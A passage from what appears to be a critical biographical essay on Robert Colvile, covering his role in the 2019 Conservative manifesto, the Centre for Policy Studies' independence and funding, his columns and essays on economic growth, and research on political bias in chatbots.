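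Wolf told the New Statesman's Samir Jeraj, in *The secret life of an election pledge*, that the basic approach was in place months before polling day, and the main pledges by the party conference in October. She thought the process was "relatively open and collaborative". Danny Kruger, an MP who also worked on the manifesto, remembered 20 or 25 people from conservative think tanks sitting around the cabinet table to offer ideas, which he believed had never happened in that way before. At a later event, Wolf said she had spent the whole campaign combining ideas into one coherent document, and people brought her suggestions until the day it went to print.

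In these accounts, the authors sound more like editors than inventors of policy, and Colvile had done editing work for most of his career. None of the accounts records which parts he wrote. Some of the manifesto's language resembles his paper, such as the hope that young people can have "a tangible stake in society" through home ownership. But Conservatives had talked about housing in this way for decades, and Wolf had read his draft, so the resemblance does not show that he wrote those passages.

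### How much came from the CPS?

Colvile claims that under him the CPS produced "dozens of policies" that the party took up in the manifesto, but he doesn't list them on his website. The claim can be roughly checked against the manifesto, the Conservative Party's *Get Brexit Done Unleash Britain's Potential* (2019), starting with the four areas in "Popular Capitalism" and adding two other CPS ideas that he mentions there.

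| CPS proposal | What the manifesto promised |
|---|---|
| No National Insurance on the first £1,000 a month | A threshold of £9,500 a year in 2020, with £12,500 as the "ultimate ambition" |
| Optional 12.5% levy on small firms' turnover | No such levy; a review of business rates and a larger Employment Allowance |
| Tax break for landlords who sell to tenants | No such tax break; long-term fixed-rate mortgages with smaller deposits |
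| Better treatment in the benefits system for people who have paid in | No such change for British workers; a five-year wait for new arrivals from the EU |
| Free ports, which exempt users from tariffs | Freeports across the United Kingdom |
| No forced sale of the family home to pay for social care | The same guarantee, with the method left to cross-party talks |

National Insurance was the CPS's clearest success, but the party adopted only part of its plan. Raising the threshold from £8,632 to £9,500 covered less than a quarter of the distance to £12,500, so many of the 2.4 million people the CPS had wanted to help would still pay the tax. The Resolution Foundation, which studies living standards, calculated that most workers would gain up to £85 a year but people on Universal Credit only up to £32, because their benefit falls as their take-home pay rises. The CPS had foreseen this problem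 and also wanted to cut the taper, the rate at which the benefit is withdrawn, but the manifesto didn't include that cut.

The CPS can reasonably claim credit for free ports, since it published Sunak's paper proposing them for Britain after Brexit. But that was in 2016, the year before Colvile became director, so the policy was not produced under him. His paper had promised further work on mortgages and described more than two million "resentful renters" who could have bought a home before the financial crisis. The manifesto made a similar argument and put the number of people locked out at more than three million.

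Atlas Network's *Centre for Policy Studies' fights to cut tax threshold in UK* (2020) lists four CPS successes: the National Insurance threshold, free ports, more power for regional government and a visa for entrepreneurs. The CPS belongs to Atlas, an international network of free-market groups. All four successes have some counterpart in the manifesto. Colvile may be able to reach dozens by counting smaller measures, but the evidence supports a handful.

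Others claimed credit too. The think tank Bright Blue listed the higher National Insurance threshold among its own policies in the manifesto, according to FE News' *Bright Blue*. The Conservative Policy Forum's *The Conservative Party Manifesto* (2019) traced 57% of the commitments to ideas from its groups of party members. Several groups can propose the same popular tax cut, so these claims can all be true without showing whose proposal persuaded the party. Johnson had already called the threshold his priority among tax cuts before Colvile joined the manifesto team.

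Colvile wrote in September that the share of six-year-olds passing the national phonics check had risen from 58% to 91%, but the manifesto, two months later, gave the rise as 58% to 82%. The 91% figure probably includes children who passed at a second attempt a year later, in which case the manifesto's comparison is the fair one.

### Science and technology in the manifesto

The party promised more on technology than Colvile had proposed in his paper. It pledged the fastest ever increase in public spending on research and development, towards a target of 2.4% of GDP across the whole economy. Some of the money would go to a new agency for high-risk, high-payoff research. The party named artificial intelligence, robotics, life sciences, clean energy and space among the industries in which Britain could take a commanding lead. Computer Weekly also highlighted a plan to raise the research tax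 credit to 13% and review whether it should cover cloud computing and data. The party promised gigabit broadband for every home and business by 2025, with £5 billion of public money to connect places that companies would not find profitable.

The manifesto predicted that automation would help to transform jobs in the 2020s, and offered a £3 billion National Skills Fund for training. It promised to let the police use biometrics and artificial intelligence "within a strict legal framework". It also promised a law to make Britain the safest place in the world to be online, while defending freedom of expression.

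Mirza, Wolf or one of many contributors could have supplied any of this, and Colvile hasn't claimed it. The promise on online safety fits poorly with his 2021 complaint to the Lords that the government was regulating speech through the technology companies. A co-author of a party manifesto doesn't have to agree with every line, so neither the pledge nor its wording is good evidence of what he thought.

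### Independence and funding

Colvile calls the CPS "one of Britain's leading independent think tanks". Its critics point to its closeness to the Conservatives and its refusal to name its donors. Hunter and Delgado describe the CPS as "an important font" of Conservative policy ideas and note that senior members of the government often attend its events. Atlas Network reports that it developed proposals with politicians including Damian Green and Priti Patel, who later became home secretary. Colvile helped to write the party's manifesto while he was director of the CPS.

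The CPS had links to the Conservative Party long before this period. A profile in Times Higher Education, apparently from shortly before the 1997 election, described the CPS as independent of the party but classified as a political organisation rather than a charity. The prime minister was its patron, and its director was a former special adviser to Kenneth Clarke, a Conservative cabinet minister.

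The CPS can be called independent in that the Conservative Party doesn't own it or approve its reports, and the party ignored several of its proposals. Colvile's leave kept his work for the party formally separate from his job. But he doesn't write as a neutral observer. In "Popular Capitalism" he treats damage to the Conservatives as damage to capitalism, and his sharpest criticism of a Conservative leader is of May, who had already left office.

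The complaint about the CPS's funding is harder to answer. In 2016, before Colvile took over, the campaign group Transparify rated the CPS "highly opaque" and counted it among the four least transparent British think tanks. (Transparify's own funding came from the Open Society Foundations, which the financier George Soros founded.) Under Colvile, in September 2023, the project Who Funds You? gave it a D on a scale from A to E. Some backers have disclosed their own funding. The Templeton Religion Trust published its grant for CapX, and Atlas Network says it has given the CPS money. None of this shows that a donor paid for a policy. But the CPS makes detailed proposals on landlords' tax bills, mortgages and business taxes, and without a list of donors outsiders can't check whether the people who would gain from them are funding the research.

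## The Sunday Times column, the think tank and artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2026

In June 2020, six months after the Conservatives won the election, Colvile began a weekly political column in the Sunday Times while remaining director of the CPS and editor-in-chief of CapX. Much of his writing since has been about why Britain's economy grows so slowly and why its politicians do so little about it.

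### How he argues in the column

Marginal Revolution's *Will the British government remain stubbornly attached to this idea?* (2022) reproduced a long extract from a column Colvile wrote in September 2022, when Liz Truss had just become prime minister and people were calling her government ideological. Colvile agreed and said the ideology was growth, to be achieved through supply-side reform (making it easier and more rewarding to produce things, mainly by cutting taxes and regulation). As evidence he cited the first moves of Kwasi Kwarteng, the new chancellor, who had removed the Treasury's most senior civil servant and set a growth target of 2.5%. Kwarteng believed the Treasury had spent decades worrying about how to distribute wealth when it should have been trying to create more of it.

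Colvile then discussed a television interview from the day before the party announced that Truss had won. Laura Kuenssberg showed Truss a chart on which her cuts to National Insurance mostly helped the rich, and Truss replied that growing the economy benefits everyone. Colvile thought this sounded obvious but was "revolutionary" in politics. He argued that refusing planning permission or adding a regulation "seems like a victimless crime" because nobody can point to the person who loses by it, but that it makes everyone poorer later.

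The principle is the best part of the column. It explains why a politician who blocks a housing estate gets thanked by the neighbours and never hears from the people who would have lived there. The defence of Truss is weaker. Kuenssberg's chart was about who would gain from a particular tax cut, and saying that growth helps everyone is no answer unless the cut produces growth. On 23 September Kwarteng announced large tax cuts without showing how he would pay for them. The price of government debt fell sharply, and Truss resigned the following month. A week after the announcement, Colvile was on a Spectator podcast discussing where the Conservatives could go next.

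In July 2025 Colvile wrote a column headed "I've always hated PR voting, but it's on the way". PR, or proportional representation, gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote. He later cited the column for a figure on the decline of the two main parties, whose combined vote share fell from 97% in 1951 to 57% in 2024. He called the decline almost a straight line once the Brexit years are left out. But those years weaken his case, because Labour and the Conservatives took more than 80% between them in 2017, so voters can go back to the big parties when a single question divides the country.

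Colvile often jokes at the expense of the people he writes about. Reviewing a book by Torsten Bell for the Spectator in June 2024, he introduced Bell as the man who "gave us the joy of the EdStone", the limestone slab on which Labour carved its pledges in 2015. The review's headline blamed the Treasury for Britain's problems, much as Kwarteng had.

### One argument in three places

Colvile reuses material across his overlapping posts. In September 2022 he wrote in his newspaper column that "Growth, in short, is a moral issue". He expanded the idea into an essay for the CPS, and CapX ran a version of it in January 2023. He controlled two of those three outlets. In a later CPS essay, his footnotes cite his own newspaper column, an article he wrote for CapX in 2017 and a long list of CPS papers, several of which he co-wrote or edited. Columnists often reuse their ideas, and he cites his earlier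 work openly, but a reader who meets the same claim in a national newspaper, a think tank paper and a comment website could easily take it for three independent opinions.

Colvile has also advised the JCB Group, which makes diggers and other heavy machinery, since 2021, according to a profile by the trade magazine Housebuilder. He sits on the advisory board of PricedOut, a campaign for affordable housing. From 2020 to 2023 he was an expert member of the Strategic Trade Advisory Group, which advised the government. The Org, a directory of company staff, places the group at the Department for International Trade. Some profiles still list his membership as current, but his profile at the Civitas Institute, part of the University of Texas at Austin, gives the end date. The same profile lists an essay he wrote for the institute in March 2026, and describes him as still at the CPS, CapX and the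 Sunday Times and still advising JCB and PricedOut.

The JCB role is the one readers would most want to know about, because JCB sells machinery and the CPS campaigned for a tax policy that makes machinery cheaper to buy. The policy, "full expensing", lets a company deduct the whole cost of new equipment from its taxable profits straight away. Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, made it permanent in autumn 2023. Colvile traces interest in the idea to research from the late 2010s, before he became an adviser, and by 2023 the Institute for Fiscal Studies, the Resolution Foundation and the Labour Party all supported it, so there is no reason to think that JCB's interests explain his view. But when he praised full expensing at length in an October 2025 essay, the author's note listed his newspaper, think tank and manifesto work and did not mention JCB.

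### "The Morality of Growth"

The CPS essay that grew out of the Truss column probably dates from around January 2023, when the CapX version appeared. In *The morality of growth*, Colvile argued that Britain's trouble began long before the recent turmoil. The rate at which the economy could grow had been falling for decades, he wrote, partly because politicians and chief executives had stopped defending the need for growth. They said they supported it but declined to do what it required.

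The timing is open to question. Hourly productivity, the output of an average hour's work, normally rose by 2.0–2.5% a year between the early 1990s and 2008, according to the Institute for Government's *How the centre of government can design better growth policy* (2026). After the financial crisis, that growth dropped below 1.0% and stayed there, which looks much more like a sudden break than a gradual decline. The series starts in December 1990, so it can't rule out an earlier decline, and productivity isn't the same as total growth. But the figures Colvile used when he returned to the subject in 2025 also suggest a break. He quoted the economist Gerard Lyons, who calculated that the economy would now be 36% larger if it had kept growing at its 1955–2007 average of 2.3% a year. Treating those 52 years as one trend makes sense only if growth held up reasonably well until the end of them.

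If the break came in 2008, a slow loss of nerve among politicians is a poor explanation for it. Colvile could reply that the crisis caused the fall and bad politics prevented the recovery. That seems more plausible to me than the longer story, and it would leave most of his recommendations intact.

His main target was "degrowth", a movement that wants to shrink what its supporters call the material size of the global economy and to put social and ecological wellbeing ahead of profit. He called it "one of the most purely wicked ideas" of recent years, in a CapX passage copied by the blogger akhaart (2023) in *Pulling up drawbridge*. He said it came from people who had known little but comfort and were telling billions of others that their hopes of a better life didn't matter. He also thought a society without growth would be politically fragile, especially once the young gave up hope of the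 rising prosperity their parents had enjoyed.

Colvile accepted that few mainstream politicians support degrowth, but thought the attitude was seeping into politics and business. He illustrated the harm it does with *The Complacent Class*, in which the American economist Tyler Cowen describes a professional class that has pulled up the drawbridge behind it. Planning rules keep ambitious workers out of the richest cities, at a cost of almost 10% of American GDP. Colvile suggested that Britain's case was far worse, "at least if our economic performance compared to America's is anything to go by". That comparison is weak evidence, since Britain could lag behind America for any number of reasons.

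Critics of growth have a better case than Colvile allowed. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge, describes someone who pays for a gym but never goes, drives to a desk job and ends up on heart medication. That person adds more to GDP than one who cycles to work and rarely sees a doctor. The example shows that growth can be a bad measure of how well people in a rich country live, but it doesn't answer Colvile's point about poor countries, where more output means clinics and electricity. In the journal Renewal, Craig Berry disputes the idea that a government must secure growth before it can afford socially useful policies. Colvile would presumably reply that the money has to come from somewhere, but some of those policies, such as training or public transport, might themselves produce growth.

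Colvile's remedy in the essay is for leaders to change their attitude, treating growth as virtuous as well as necessary, and to say so. This resembles his 2008 advice that the political parties change their mindset about the internet, and it has the same limitation. A minister convinced that growth is a moral duty still faces opposition from neighbours who don't want a housing estate.

### Incentives and "meta-laws"

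Colvile addressed that problem in October 2025 in *The Responsible Society*, an essay for the centenary of Margaret Thatcher's birth. He began with a long list of the failures of the Conservative governments of 2010 to 2024. The list included a rise in tax from 32% to 36% of GDP and net migration that peaked at 906,000 a year, and he followed most entries with a variation on "So much for being the party of low taxes". He blamed a lack of philosophy, arguing that each leader promised to be the opposite of the last and that officials never knew what the government was for.

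His more interesting claim is that incentives make the state grow, so it will grow back after any cuts unless those incentives change. His main example is the triple lock, which raises the state pension each year by inflation, average earnings or 2.5%, whichever is highest. The Conservatives accepted it in the coalition talks of 2010, when officials put the cost at £50 million a year. It now costs £15.5 billion. The number of pensioners keeps rising, and people over 55 cast the majority of votes in most constituencies, so no party dares to end it. Colvile calls it "an awful policy". He doesn't mention that the 2019 manifesto, which he helped to write, promised to keep it, though that promise illustrates his argument well.

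Full expensing is his example of a good policy that is equally hard to undo, because no politician wants to be the one who taxes investment. He would like more policies like it. The boldest would turn National Insurance into personal savings accounts, similar to Singapore's, that people could use for a deposit on a home, retraining or care in old age. He admits this is "a distant dream", since the government already spends the money on other things.

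He also complains of "meta-laws", his term for duties such as equality or environmental protection that officials treat as absolute, when he thinks politicians should weigh them against other aims. For example, Natural England, the conservation agency, protected land meant for the centre of a new town at Ebbsfleet for the sake of some spiders, and maintained that the law prevented it from considering the social and economic effects.

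His evidence on regulation comes from a CPS project with Tom Clougherty, for which the policy team went through the official impact assessments for legislation of the 2010s. The best find concerns MiFID II, a set of financial rules that officials had estimated would have a net cost of £115.2 million a year. Someone filled in the form wrongly, and the government's official position became that the rules would benefit the economy by £115.20. The error is damning evidence of poor checking, but it reveals less about the true cost. For that, Colvile relies on people in finance, who all told him that the estimate was at least ten times too low. They may be right, but they have to comply with the rules, which gives them a reason to overstate the cost.

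The essay is weakest in its explanation of causes. Colvile reports a calculation by the MP Neil O'Brien that the chancellor would have another £84 billion to spend if the population had the same age structure as in 2004, but Britain would have aged under any philosophy. Some of his comparisons with America also make his case look stronger than it is. He writes that 34% of American families take home more than $150,000 a year, against 2–3% of British households, but American statistics on families exclude people living alone, who tend to have lower incomes.

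### Artificial intelligence

*The Responsible Society* doesn't mention AI, which is surprising in an essay that looks so far ahead. Colvile writes that Britain would need growth of 2.9% a year for the next fifty years just to hold spending on the elderly at its present share of GDP, and he treats this as plainly out of reach. Many economists would now first ask whether AI might change that. The version he wrote for the Spectator mentions AI only in the form of a Thatcher chatbot, which he lists with the portraits and cardboard cut-outs at the Conservative conference.

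He had shown more curiosity about AI in "Dancing with robots", a Spectator article from before he had the column. He wrote that AI was "not so much sweeping across our world as seeping into it", and described how a Google network learned on its own to recognise cats from ten million YouTube images in 2012.

More recently, Colvile has taken up the question of whether chatbots lean to the left. In October 2024 the CPS published a report by the researcher David Rozado, who concluded that most of them do. In a social media thread, Colvile said the problem lay in the foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build their products, and doubted that there was an easy fix.

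Earlier research on the subject had been fairly criticised. Willison's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* relayed a rebuttal of a widely reported 2023 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper had tested an older model instead of ChatGPT itself, and had made it choose between four degrees of agreement with political statements. When Narayanan and Kapoor asked open questions, they were far more likely to get neutral answers.

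Later studies avoided this objection. One, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, used a political questionnaire as only one of four methods. The others compared chatbots' language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, examined the policies they recommended, and measured how warmly they wrote about politicians on each side. All four pointed to a left-leaning tendency in most chatbots, though its strength varied. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reported that ordinary users, both Republicans and Democrats, also saw a lean to the left when models discussed contentious topics. So Colvile is probably right that the bias was real, at least in the models of the time, which their makers have since replaced.

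His explanation of where the lean comes from is weaker. AI companies first train a model on a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it behaves like an assistant. In another study by Rozado, which The Decoder summarised in *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left than X*, the models seemed politically neutral after the first stage, which suggests that the lean comes from the fine-tuning. Rozado couldn't be sure, because a bias picked up in the first stage might show only after the second.

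The cause matters because fine-tuning is much cheaper to change. The Manhattan Institute's study notes that a fairly inexpensive round of fine-tuning can move a model to the left, the centre or the right, and Harrison reports that many models become more neutral, and more trusted, when told to be neutral. Both findings count against Colvile's doubt about easy fixes, though it is still difficult to decide what a neutral answer would be.

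The economist Paul Krugman thinks the supposedly left-wing answer to some questions is just the accurate one. In *The Road to MechaHitler*, he asked a chatbot whether tax cuts pay for themselves, and it answered that they rarely, if ever, do so in full. He expected this to infuriate American Republicans. It shouldn't trouble Colvile, who wrote in 2025 that Thatcher was "utterly scornful" of people who forgot that tax cuts had to be paid for. But Krugman's point applies only to questions that evidence can settle, and whether the state should spend more on pensions or on defence isn't one of them. A chatbot that consistently leaned one way on such questions would still be biased.
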